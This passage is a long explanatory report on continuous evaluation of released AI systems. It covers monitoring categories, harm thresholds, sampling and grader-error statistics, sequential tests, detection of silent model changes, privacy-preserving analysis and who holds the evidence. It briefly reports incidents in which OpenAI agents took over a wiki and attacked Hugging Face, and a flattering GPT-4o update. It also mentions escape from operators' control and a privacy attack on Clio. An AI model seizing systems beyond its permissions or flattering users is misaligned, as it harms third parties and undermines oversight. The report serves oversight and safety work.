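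Publication is also selective. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI spoke publicly about agents that had taken over a German wiki only after Reuters reported the takeover. The company said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and Fortune (2026) noted that no US law required it to disclose the incident. When OpenAI published a reporting framework on 16 September, its first reports covered six incidents but not the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware suggests that the breach was left out because the framework puts cases affecting third parties on a slower track to publication.

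Independent investigation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. OpenAI chose which dates METR's researchers could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. The researchers stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

The detection times in the table are probably shorter than is typical, because they cover only failures that somebody detected. Break-ins are also easier to find than most harm from AI, because they leave traces in logs and some victims have security teams. None of the five cases involves an integrator or a deployer, and harm from their products tends to surface, if at all, through complaints or lawsuits.

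The record is also biased the other way, since there is usually no incident to report when a test finds a fault and the developer fixes it before release. Five failures therefore can't show what share of problems pre-release testing misses, because that would also require a count of the problems it caught.

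## What does continuous evaluation after release involve?

Continuous evaluation pairs each warning with a response agreed in advance. OpenAI received several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but its staff had no agreed response to them. NIST AI 800-4, which Rao and colleagues published in March 2026, is the broadest survey of what to measure.

### NIST's six categories

Staff at the US testing centre began with 23 papers and sorted them into draft categories, with some help from three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 people. Participants in the largest workshop proposed their own categories before they saw the draft. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the collection of papers, which had grown to 87. The study describes what practitioners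 do and worry about, but doesn't test which methods work.

| Category | What it asks | On the pharmacy assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Does it still advise against ibuprofen for someone on warfarin? |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Does the drug-interaction database respond every time? |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and are its answers good? | Do customers understand the warning and follow it? |
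| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Can someone trick it into revealing another customer's prescriptions? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules that apply to it? | Does it delete health data when the law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do customers stop consulting pharmacists about problems the assistant can't see? |

One fault can belong to two categories. If the link to the interaction database fails and the model answers from memory, an operational fault leads to a missing warning. Ordinary technical checks would not detect the fault, because the assistant is online and replying quickly. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, call such faults silent failures. They reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring and found that none covered a whole system, from the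 incoming data to the effect on the business.

Workshop participants talked about human factors proportionally more than the papers did, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject.

### Choosing harms and limits

Before release, the software firm and the pharmacy chain have to decide which failures matter. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, written mostly by Google staff, recommends starting from users' main tasks. For the pharmacy, one such task would be checking whether two medicines are safe together. The paper also advises clinicians and developers to set the passing marks jointly for each product, because no universal number suits every use. The limits might look like this, with invented figures:

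| Harm | Investigate | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a dangerous drug combination | 2 per 10,000 questions about combinations | At 5 per 10,000, send all such questions to a pharmacist |
| Reveals another customer's data | Any suspected case | At one confirmed case, switch the assistant off |
| Sends harmless questions to a pharmacist | 10% of harmless questions | At 20%, restore the previous instructions |

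The last row guards against the problem described by Goodhart's law, which workshop participants raised. The law holds that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. If the firm counted only dangerous answers, it could reach zero by referring every question to a pharmacist, which would make the assistant useless.

Each type of harm needs its own limit because a single score can hide a serious fault. If an update removes 300 confusing answers per 10,000 and adds three dangerous ones, the total number of bad answers falls by 297, but few pharmacists would approve it.

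Some harms, such as customers' growing reliance on the assistant, are hard to measure. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, advise developers to track important risks, including those they can't yet measure. The pharmacy could interview a few customers every month until it has a better method.

The firm should write the limits down before launch. Once it has customers and revenue to protect, it will be tempted to accept whatever rate it observes.

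### Recording a baseline

The firm needs a baseline to notice that an assistant has become worse. It can get one from a shadow trial, in which the assistant drafts answers to real questions, only the pharmacists see the drafts, and they mark them to measure the error rate. The firm should also have someone mark the pharmacists' own answers to the same questions, so that it can tell whether one missed warning per 2,000 questions is better or worse than the service customers had before.

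The baseline also has to include the versions of the model, instructions, filter and database that produced it. If the firm stores these details with every later conversation, it can trace a fault in March to a change in February. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that records should also cover the organisation's decisions, such as who approved a change and what safeguards were in place.

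### Collecting signals

Once customers are using the assistant, the firm can draw a random sample of their conversations each week. Only a random sample gives a fair estimate of how often something goes wrong, because people who complain are not typical. Workshop participants said that the customers who respond to automated surveys are mostly unhappy ones, and that some harmed people never learn that they can report a problem.

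Complaints are still useful, because people notice faults that nobody has programmed software to look for. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in cloud services that run generative AI. People reported 38.3% of the incidents, and automated monitors detected the rest. Those were faults in the services themselves, so the share that people report could be quite different for bad medical advice.

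The firm can also put the same 500 questions to the assistant every night. This test is most useful alongside the random sample. If the assistant's scores fall on both, the system has probably changed. If they fall only on real conversations, customers are probably asking different things, and the firm should find out who those customers are before it concludes that the model is at fault. The fixed questions become less useful if the firm adjusts the assistant's instructions to suit them, so it should keep some back and replace others regularly.

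None of this shows what customers do after they close the chat window. To find out, the pharmacy needs a field study, such as phoning 100 customers a week later to ask whether they took the ibuprofen anyway. *Statement 38*, part of an Australian government standard for AI, notes that surveys may be cheap but that interviewing people in person or watching them use a system could give better insights. It also tells agencies to look for missing data, such as a group of people who aren't using the system. If older customers have stopped using the pharmacy assistant, the pharmacy won't learn why from the assistant's conversations.

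The pharmacy can learn about faults it hasn't met from other organisations' incident reports. A hospital using the same underlying model might find, for example, that the model confuses two similarly named drugs. But workshop participants complained that incident tracking depends heavily on news coverage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI also lacks the kind of widely adopted system for recording near misses that established high-risk industries have.

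### Grading the answers

Pharmacists judge medical advice well but slowly, so companies often use a second AI model as a grader. The Google-led paper recommends a grader from a different model family, since models tend to rate their own output more highly, and says developers must check the grader against experts. But two physicians marking the same answers commonly differ by 30 to 40% or more. The firm can have several models check each answer, clear low-risk answers automatically and send doubtful or dangerous ones to a pharmacist. Grader error and sample size both limit how small a change the firm can detect.

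### Responding when the system passes a limit

The mildest response is to warn the pharmacies that the assistant has been missing interactions with blood thinners, so that staff can watch for them. The firm can also restrict the assistant, for example by blocking questions about drug combinations while leaving the rest of the service running. It can revert to an earlier version, or withdraw the product.

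Withdrawing the assistant isn't always the safest choice, because a customer who finds it switched off late at night may ask a general chatbot that has no interaction database. When the fault is confined to one topic, restricting that topic does less damage.

The software firm can revert its own instructions in minutes, but it can't revert to a model that the laboratory has retired. Reverting also brings back the faults that the update had fixed.

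Somebody must have the authority to act, including at weekends. *AI Application Operations* (2026), a framework for organisations that run AI applications, describes "runbooks", written guides to who is responsible for a problem, how to assess it and when to return to an earlier version. Staff log each response and the signal that prompted it. A runbook for the pharmacy assistant might let the on-call engineer block drug-combination questions without waiting for a manager.

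Workshop participants said there was often no clear plan for what to do after someone detected an anomaly. Naveed and colleagues found that software does much of the observing and detecting, while people still do much of the investigating and responding. A company that buys more automated alerts without hiring people to deal with them may therefore gain very little. Staff who get too many false alarms can also learn to ignore the real ones.

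### How often to check

"Does continuous really mean continuous?" one workshop participant asked, and NIST left the question open. A simple calculation helps to answer it. Suppose a fault starts at a random moment between two checks that are *T* days apart, and the next check finds it. On average, the fault runs for *T*/2 days before anyone notices. If the company then needs *r* days to investigate and act, and the fault produces *h* harmful answers a day, the total is

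harmful answers ≈ *h* × (*T*/2 + *r*)

In the earlier example, an assistant with 50,000 conversations a day gave five dangerous answers daily. At that rate, the average harm from the fault is:

| Checks | Company acts within a day | Company acts within two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 22.5 answers | 17.9 answers |
| Daily | 7.5 answers | 2.9 answers |
| Hourly | 5.1 answers | 0.5 answers |

Moving from weekly to daily checks helps a great deal, but hourly checks add little unless the company can also act quickly. Their benefit also depends on the next check always finding the fault. That is optimistic, because the assistant handles about 2,100 conversations an hour and only about one hour in five would contain even one dangerous answer. Hourly checks suit common faults, and rare ones that software can recognise immediately, such as a reply that contains another customer's name.

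### Events that should trigger a check

A company should also check whenever something changes, whatever its calendar says. For the pharmacy assistant, the triggers would include:

- the laboratory replaces or adjusts the model;
- the software firm edits the instructions, filter or tools;
- medical guidance or the interaction database changes;
- the pharmacy opens the service to new customers, for instance in another language;
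- complaints or near misses cluster around one subject;
- another company reports a fault in a product built on the same model, or someone publishes a new way past its safeguards.

The company can test changes before all its customers get them. *AI Application Operations* describes two methods. In a shadow release, the new version answers the same questions as the old one, but customers see only the old answers. In a canary release, a small share of customers get the new version, and the company extends it to everyone only if the measurements stay within limits. A shadow release can't show how people react to the new answers, because they are replying to the old ones. A canary release can show this only if the company measures the right thing, which OpenAI failed to do in its trial of the flattering GPT-4o update.

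The software firm can prepare for the laboratory's changes by asking for advance notice in its contract, or by staying on a fixed version of the model for as long as the laboratory offers one. If it can do neither, the results of the nightly fixed questions may be its first sign of a change.

### What companies do today

Developers usually monitor in layers, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Fast filters screen messages and replies as they pass, slower classifiers examine suspicious ones, and developers periodically review stored logs for patterns that both missed. OpenAI also grades samples of ChatGPT's real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did to check their forecasts.

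Sidhu and colleagues also compared the public safety frameworks of 11 developers. Eight offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. Six clearly describe monitoring their models' outputs, and the other five are vague about it. Only Microsoft and Nvidia mention a way to trace outputs after they leave the company. They rated OpenAI's description of output monitoring as vague, although OpenAI has published detailed measurements elsewhere.

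Some developers also supply monitoring tools to integrators and deployers. In May 2025 Microsoft released one that lets customers evaluate their AI applications and agents while they are in use. A software firm could use such a tool on the pharmacy assistant, but the firm would still have to decide what counts as a bad answer.

There is much less public evidence about deployers. A healthcare review cited by Naveed and colleagues found little evidence or practical guidance on how to monitor AI's performance in that field. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' own review that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation of it, 24 report only offline or controlled tests, and nine report testing it in live use. For generative AI, much of the evidence comes from vendors' own claims.

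### Studying conversations without exposing people

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so reading their conversations to make a product safer can harm them. Anthropic's tool Clio tries to avoid this by having models read the conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes its stages. One model writes a short description of what each user asked for, leaving out personal details. A second turns the descriptions into numbers so that software can group similar conversations. A third summarises each group, and a fourth rates the summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy. Clio also drops small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.

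These layers reduce the risk without giving a guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* presents an attack that extracts private information from Clio's output. *Urania* (2025) takes a stricter approach, called differential privacy. Let *D* be a set of conversations, *D*′ the same set without one person's conversation, and *M* the method that produces a summary. For every possible summary *s*, the method must satisfy

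Pr[*M*(*D*) = *s*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) = *s*]

The same must hold with *D* and *D*′ swapped. The number ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 1, a summary that had a 1% chance of appearing without a customer's conversation has at most about a 2.7% chance with it, so a reader learns little about whether she took part or what she wrote. Practical systems often relax the condition slightly. To meet such a guarantee, *Urania* uses only keywords that several conversations share.

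Both approaches hide rare events, which is a drawback for continuous evaluation. If the pharmacy assistant recommended a fatal dose in 30 conversations, a tool that drops groups smaller than 50 could remove those conversations from its results. Such tools are better for learning what people use a product for, though Rao and colleagues note that Clio can't establish what users intended. To count failures, a company can have an automated grader mark each conversation and pass on only the totals, then let a few authorised reviewers read flagged cases with names removed. Reviewers would see some private material, but far less than if they read everything.

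Sidhu and colleagues propose that companies either obtain users' informed consent or anonymise the data rigorously. They warn that attackers can sometimes identify people in anonymised data, and that deleting details for privacy can prevent investigators from reconstructing an incident.

### What public bodies do

*Statement 38* requires Australian government agencies to test their AI systems periodically after deployment and to make sure operators understand when, why and how to intervene. Agencies must also monitor cost, because AI can be much more expensive to run than ordinary software.

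NIST reports that the US testing centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, in April 2026. The centre has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI at the point of purchase. NIST has begun planning guidance on how to respond to AI incidents. The outline includes both criminal misuse and flattery that encourages delusions.

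These American efforts mostly concern models rather than the products built on them, and a test at the time of purchase is a poor guide to the same product a year later. Participants in NIST's workshops said outside evaluations were often one-off and asked how to set up lasting arrangements.

### What gets in the way

When a customer complains about the pharmacy assistant, the pharmacy may hold the complaint, the software firm may hold the instructions in force that day, and the laboratory may hold the details of the model. Privacy law and contracts may prevent them from sharing these records. Rao and colleagues found that scattered logs make monitoring difficult even within one company's systems. When staff use AI through personal accounts, their employer has no record of it.

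Practitioners also lack agreed methods. They told NIST that it was often unclear what to monitor and how, and that they had no trusted list of tools. This is partly because most standards for managing AI risk date from when systems did one narrow job, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. A standard error rate is easier to define for software that reads X-rays than for an assistant that answers any question.

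Competition from rivals that release products quickly discourages companies from spending time on monitoring. Participants said that developers have little reason to build monitoring features unless customers want to pay for them. Skilled staff are scarce, and an organisation without them may develop blind spots and become overconfident in its results. Even willing organisations can wait months for internal approval of a field study.

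The workshops didn't measure how common these obstacles are. NIST invited participants to the smaller workshops because of their experience with monitoring, so organisations that do no monitoring were probably under-represented.

### Are customers being used as test subjects?

If a company relies on ordinary use to reveal its product's faults, the people who encounter those faults first bear the harm. A pharmacy's customers, for example, haven't agreed to take part in an experiment, and some of the people affected, such as a child whose father asks about a dose, never chose to use the product.

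Defenders of continuous evaluation can reply that customers face the same faults whether or not anyone measures them, and that measuring shortens the time customers are exposed. This is a good answer if the company would have released the same product anyway, but not if the company or a regulator accepts less testing beforehand because monitoring is promised. To prevent this, the standard for release should stay the same however good the later monitoring is.

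Releasing in stages also limits the harm. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations, a full launch at 50,000 conversations a day produces 50 dangerous answers daily. A launch to 1% of customers produces one every two days. The company would need a hundred times as long to collect the same number of conversations, so a small launch can find common faults but is likely to miss rare ones.

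Observing a service also differs from experimenting on its users. Clear notice and strong anonymisation seem a reasonable minimum for observation. If the firm gives some customers a version it suspects is riskier, to see what happens to them, it is running a trial and should ask for their consent, as medical researchers do.

### Does constant measurement cost too much?

Workshop participants said that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. Reading every conversation would be impractical, since 50,000 a day at two minutes each would occupy more than 200 full-time pharmacists. But one pharmacist could read a random sample of 200 a week in less than seven hours.

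Combining methods lets the firm check more conversations on the same budget. A cheap filter could screen all 50,000 conversations and flag 500. A model grader could clear 450 of those, and a pharmacist could read the other 50 in under two hours. The firm would still need the random sample to find out what the filter misses. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating AI risk during use, describes work by Hua and colleagues on combining several monitors to catch as many bad outputs as possible within an average budget.

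The objection is stronger for small companies. A firm with 100 conversations a day needs the same logs and grading rules as a larger one, but has much less revenue to pay for them. Its best option may be to share the work with other firms that use the same product. Long agent sessions are also expensive to grade at any scale. But not every AI feature needs this much attention, and an address for complaints is enough for a tool that tells customers a pharmacy's opening hours.

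### Harms that can't wait

Continuous evaluation suits harms that a company can count, contain and put right, but not biological weapons, attacks on power grids or a model's escape from its operators' control. Limits for those have to be based on abilities that the model shows in a test. The US government's risk framework, which Barrett and colleagues quote, says that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them.

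Monitoring is still useful after such a model is released. The developer can look for people trying to misuse it, and can repeat the ability tests when new tools or prompting techniques appear.

Ordinary products can also cause harms that should be tested for before release. A pharmacy has no excuse for discovering that its assistant overlooks warfarin only after a customer suffers internal bleeding. The most dangerous drug combinations are already known, so the software firm can test the assistant on each one before release, using several wordings and repeating each test.

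## How much must be checked to notice that a system has got worse?

A limit on harmful answers is useful only if the software firm grades enough conversations to notice when the assistant exceeds it. An assistant in use normally has a known failure rate, and the firm needs to detect a rise in that rate. The rule of three does not fit this case because it applies to tests that found no failures.

### Eight days to notice a doubling

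Suppose the pharmacy assistant gives harmful advice in 20 of every 100,000 conversations, and a model update doubles that to 40. The firm grades a random 5,000 of each day's 50,000 conversations. It uses a one-sided test, which detects only increases, and wants a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling.

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the institute's statistics handbook, gives the number of conversations *N* for such a test:

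*N* = ((1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀))²

The old rate is *p*₀ and the new one is *p*₁. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 80% chance of detecting a real change. With rates of 0.0002 and 0.0004, the numerator is about 0.0401. Dividing by the difference between the rates, 0.0002, gives 200.5, and squaring that gives about 40,200 conversations, or eight days of grading.

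In 40,000 conversations the firm would expect eight harmful answers at the old rate and 16 at the new one, so it would raise the alarm at 13. With counts this small, the formula slightly underestimates the number of conversations needed, and the true chance of a false alarm is about 6%. The handbook's correction adds 5,000 conversations, which brings the time needed to nine days.

During the eight days, the assistant gives about ten extra harmful answers a day, or 80 in all. The same calculation for other increases gives a less obvious result:

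| Harmful answers per 100,000 rise from 20 to | Conversations to grade | Days at 5,000 a day | Extra harmful answers meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 143,000 | 29 | 143 |
| 40 | 40,200 | 8 | 80 |
| 60 | 12,000 | 2.4 | 48 |

The smallest rise does the most harm before the firm notices it. If the firm graded all 50,000 conversations, it would notice a doubling in less than a day, after about eight extra harmful answers.

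These figures hold only if the firm knows the old rate exactly. If it also has to estimate the old rate from a sample, it needs about 93,000 conversations from before the update and the same number from after.

The formula gives roughly eight divided by the old rate as the number of conversations needed to notice a doubling, so rarer harms need proportionally more grading. OpenAI estimated its recent models' real misbehaviour rates from at least about 200,000 conversations per model. That is enough to notice a doubling from 4 per 100,000 but not from 1 per 100,000, which would take about 800,000. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same difficulty with AI agents. Two thousand runs per model typically produced no failure, and measuring the rates directly took a few hundred thousand. The paper's shortcut is to alter a model step by step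 until the failure becomes common, then extrapolate back to the real version. The estimate came within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts, partly by luck, according to the paper. The software firm couldn't use this method through an ordinary connection to the laboratory's model.

### When the grader makes mistakes

At two minutes each, 5,000 conversations a day would occupy about 20 pharmacists, so the firm will probably use an AI model as the grader. Suppose the grader catches 90% of harmful answers, which is its sensitivity, and correctly passes 99.9% of harmless ones, which is its specificity. In 100,000 conversations it produces these flags:

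| | 20 harmful answers | 40 harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged | 18 | 36 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 100 | 100 |
| All flags | 118 | 136 |

Because almost all answers are harmless, a grader that wrongly flags only one harmless answer in 1,000 still produces far more false flags than true ones. When the number of harmful answers doubles, the total number of flags rises by only 15%.

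A correction recovers the true rate. The flagged rate is the sum of the true flags and the false ones:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the lower rate, the formula gives (0.00118 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00018 / 0.899, or about 0.0002, which is the 20 per 100,000 the example started with. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders and adds a margin of error that allows for uncertainty about the grader's accuracy.

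For rare harms, that uncertainty is the main problem. To measure specificity, pharmacists must mark answers that the grader has also marked. If they check 10,000 harmless answers, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a margin of about 70 per 100,000 either way on an estimate of 20. Reducing the margin to 10 would take nearly half a million checked answers. The grader's specificity may also slip. A fall from 99.9% to 99.88% would raise the flags from 118 to 138, and harm would appear to have doubled.

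The firm can still watch for a rise in the flagged rate, provided the grader stays the same. But by the sample-size formula it would need about 237,000 conversations to detect a doubling, or 47 days at 5,000 a day, with some 470 extra harmful answers in the meantime. It would need far fewer if a pharmacist read every flagged answer and discarded the false ones, which is little work at about six flags a day. A doubling then raises confirmed cases from 18 to 36 per 100,000, and the firm needs about 45,000 conversations, or nine days, to detect it.

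*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check at Pinterest. Every day, the company measures what share of views goes to posts that break its rules, using an AI model to label a sample of posts. When the measured rate jumps, staff rerun the labelling on the same posts and send those that affect the result most to human experts before they accept the change as real. They normally report the uncorrected rate, but they apply the correction formula when the false-flag rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, when the gap between the AI's labels and human ones nears the smallest change they want to detect, or when a review after an alert confirms that the labels were biased. In the pharmacy example, the false-flag rate is about 85% of the measured rate, far above the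 one-tenth threshold.

Reading only the flagged answers misses harmful answers that the grader passes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader used on AI agents that handle customer transactions. The grader caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and on one set of conversations it flagged nothing. The correction formula is little use for so poor a grader, because its result becomes unstable when sensitivity plus specificity is close to 1 (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). With a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 85%, for example, the formula divides by 0.05, which multiplies any error in the flagged rate by 20. The firm should therefore also have pharmacists read some answers that the grader passed.

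### Looking every day

The eight-day test assumes that the firm checks the result only once, at the end. Few managers would wait that long, and with a dashboard that updates daily they may be tempted to act on any bad day. If the firm ran a separate test each day with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Testing the growing total every day also makes a false alarm more likely, though by less, since each test is another chance to cross the threshold by luck.

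Sequential tests allow the firm to check the results as often as it likes. *WATCH* (2025), a paper on monitoring AI in use, traces them back to the statistician Abraham Wald's test of 1945. In a simple version, the firm calculates how likely the results so far would be if 40 in every 100,000 answers were harmful, and divides that by how likely they would be if 20 were. This ratio starts at 1. Each harmful answer doubles it, because such an answer is twice as likely at the higher rate, and each harmless one lowers it slightly. A day of 5,000 harmless answers reduces it to 37% of its previous value. If the true rate is still 20 per 100,000, the chance that the ratio will ever reach 20 is at most 5%. The firm can therefore raise an alarm when the ratio reaches 20, and its risk of a false alarm stays within that limit however many times it looks.

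If the rate doubles on the day the firm starts counting, the alarm comes after eight or nine days on average, about as long as the fixed test takes. The advantage is greater for worse faults. If the rate jumps tenfold, the ratio passes 20 in about half a day, after roughly 50 extra harmful answers. A firm that waited for its eight-day test to finish would allow about 720 extra.

The simple ratio works badly for a fault that begins later. During a good month it falls to around 0.0001, and after a doubling it would need about another month to climb to 20. The control chart that E. S. Page published in 1954, known as CUSUM, solves this by not letting the score fall below its starting point. For the pharmacy assistant, the daily rule is

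new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + harmful answers found today − 1.44)

The firm expects one harmful answer a day in its sample at the old rate and two after a doubling, and the 1.44 subtracted each day lies between these numbers. On a day with no harmful answers the score falls, and on a day with four it rises by 2.56. An alarm line at 8.5 guarantees an average of about a year or more between false alarms, and the chart then takes roughly two weeks to detect a doubling. A lower line would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this trade-off as the central problem of monitoring.

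An alarm doesn't show what caused a change, and some changes are harmless. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequential test with an adjustable tolerance, so that a company can ignore small shifts. The test detected changes in toxic language and translation quality with hundreds of prompts. Samples that small can be enough when a change affects many answers, but a sample of that size from the pharmacy assistant would usually contain no harmful advice.

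### Looking where trouble is likely

If the firm grades conversations at random, it spends most of its effort on low-risk ones, such as those about opening hours and hay fever. It can find more harmful answers with the same effort by grading risky conversations more often, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it calculates the rate of harmful answers.

Suppose a simple filter picks out the 1,000 of the day's 50,000 conversations that mention blood thinners, pregnancy or children's doses. On an average day, these include eight of the ten harmful answers. If the firm grades all 1,000 and a random 4,000 of the rest, it will find about eight harmful answers, compared with about one in a random sample of 5,000.

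The firm can't simply report eight harmful answers in 5,000, which would be eight times the true rate. Each graded conversation has to count as one divided by its chance of selection:

estimated rate = (sum of 1/*π* over the harmful conversations) / (sum of 1/*π* over all graded conversations)

Here *π* is the chance that the firm selected a given conversation. It is 1 for the risky group and 4,000/49,000 for the others, so each of the others counts as 12.25 conversations. On average the numerator is 8 + 2 = 10 and the denominator is 50,000, which gives 20 per 100,000. This estimate is about as precise as one from a random sample of 15,000 conversations.

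Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the conversations that the filter marks as safe, so the firm has to keep sampling them. If an update made the assistant give bad advice about hay fever tablets, the firm would never find out by grading only risky conversations.

Pinterest samples posts based on how many people saw them and on a risk score from its safety software. Dobi and colleagues give every post some chance of selection, even if it has no score. They warn that relying too heavily on the score makes the estimated violation rate less precise, because a single violation among posts rated "safe" then has too much influence on it. The rates they measured were only weakly related to confirmed user reports, which suggests that complaints alone would be a poor substitute for sampling.

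### Has the laboratory changed the model?

If the laboratory replaces the model without telling anyone, the firm would like to know before harmful answers accumulate. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew wide attention to such changes by comparing versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Their method was not a practical way to detect secret changes, because it took thousands of questions and compared versions that were openly labelled as different.

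Later methods look for any change in the model instead of testing its skills. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent models the letter "x" every hour and asked for a reply of one token (a short piece of text). Some services return the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, but a shift in their average shows that something has changed. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a method based on benchmark questions.

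The researchers watched 189 endpoints, the addresses where companies serve particular models, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with downloadable weights, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, but xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Without confirmation, the researchers can't be sure how many of the 37 were real. Only 23% of the working endpoints they tried on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many AI providers, returned the probabilities.

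*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model with a few repeated requests. The method uses very short prompts that leave the model almost evenly divided between two first words for its reply, even on its least random setting. A tiny change to the model usually tips it towards one of them. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes at eight. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, the method found no suitable prompts for about a fifth.

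Providers can also miss their own faults. The same paper cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

These checks can't show whether the new model is worse on warfarin, or even whether the change was in the model or the computers running it. They are most useful for deciding when to test further. For a few dollars a year, the firm can learn within a day or so that something has changed, then run its fixed medical questions and grade more real conversations. A provider could try to recognise the checks and answer them with the old model. Small firms could share the work, and *You've Changed* (2025), which detects changes by comparing samples of a model's writing over time, proposes that developers run "observatories" to do this.

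### Harms that leave no trace

These calculations count only harms that are visible in the conversation. A customer may ask about ibuprofen without mentioning that he takes warfarin, receive advice that would suit most people, and suffer a bleed ten days later. A careful pharmacist might mark the answer down if the assistant didn't ask about his other medicines, but if it asked and he forgot the warfarin, the transcript would look faultless. Even grading all 50,000 conversations a day would not reveal the injury.

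The correction formula can't help either, because the firm measures the grader's sensitivity against pharmacists who read the same transcripts. The formula brings the grader's count closer to the pharmacists' count, which omits any harm the pharmacists can't see. Harm that builds up over several conversations is also easy to miss. Williams and colleagues, for instance, had their graders label only the last reply in each conversation.

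Vadlamani and colleagues note that people may learn late, or never, whether a system's decisions were right. Their paper, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), considers using substitute signals in the meantime. The pharmacy might track repeat questions about the same symptom or customers who stop collecting a prescription, but somebody would first have to show that such signals are correlated with real injuries. Follow-up calls would measure harm more directly, but at 100 calls a week and a rate of 20 per 100,000, the pharmacy would reach one affected customer about every 50 weeks. Hospital records could cover many more people, but the hospitals hold them, not the pharmacy, and they seldom include what a patient asked a chatbot.

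## Who has enough access to evaluate a released system?

If a customer suffered a bleed after following the pharmacy assistant's advice, neither the hospital nor any company in the supply chain could work out what went wrong from its own records alone, and a regulator or university researcher would start with no records.

### What each party can see

| Party | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
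|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's weights, training and test results, and conversations in its own products | Integrators' filters and databases, and what users do afterwards |
| Hosting company | Traffic, outages and the version in service | How the developer trained the model; contracts may bar it from reading messages |
| Integrator | Conversations, instructions, tools and filters | Training data and unannounced changes to the model |
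| Deployer | Complaints, purchases and some outcomes | The model, and sometimes the conversations |
| User | His own conversation and what followed | Anyone else's conversation |
| Regulator | What the law or the company lets it see | Usually the live service |
| Outside researcher | Answers to her own questions | Real conversations and the model's workings |

The developer knows the most about the model, but it may see little of what business customers do with it. Developers commonly promise these customers not to train on their data and to delete logs after a short period, often 30 days. Some large customers negotiate for no storage. Under such terms, the developer could still scan messages for abuse as they arrive, but it couldn't go back in March to check what the pharmacy assistant told people in January. If the software firm reaches the model through a cloud provider, the developer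 may never receive the conversations.

The software firm is usually best placed to evaluate the assistant regularly, because it has the conversation transcripts and can change the instructions when something is wrong. However, it also has a commercial reason not to look too closely for problems. The pharmacy chain can phone a customer and ask what happened, but it may get only a monthly summary from the firm unless its contract entitles it to the transcripts.

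Vadlamani and colleagues sort auditors by access. A company's own teams typically have "white-box" access, so they can inspect a system's internals. Independent researchers and users have "black-box" access, so they can only send inputs and read the outputs. Trusted outside auditors get something in between, such as documents and controlled tests, and regulators get either this or white-box access. The list leaves out hosting companies, integrators and deployers, although they hold much of the evidence about a released product.

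### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights can see very little of how people use it. A software firm could run the model on its own computers, and the developer would receive none of the messages. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one download may serve a hobbyist or a company with a million customers. People can also retrain the model and remove its safeguards, so the version that causes harm may not be the one the developer tested.

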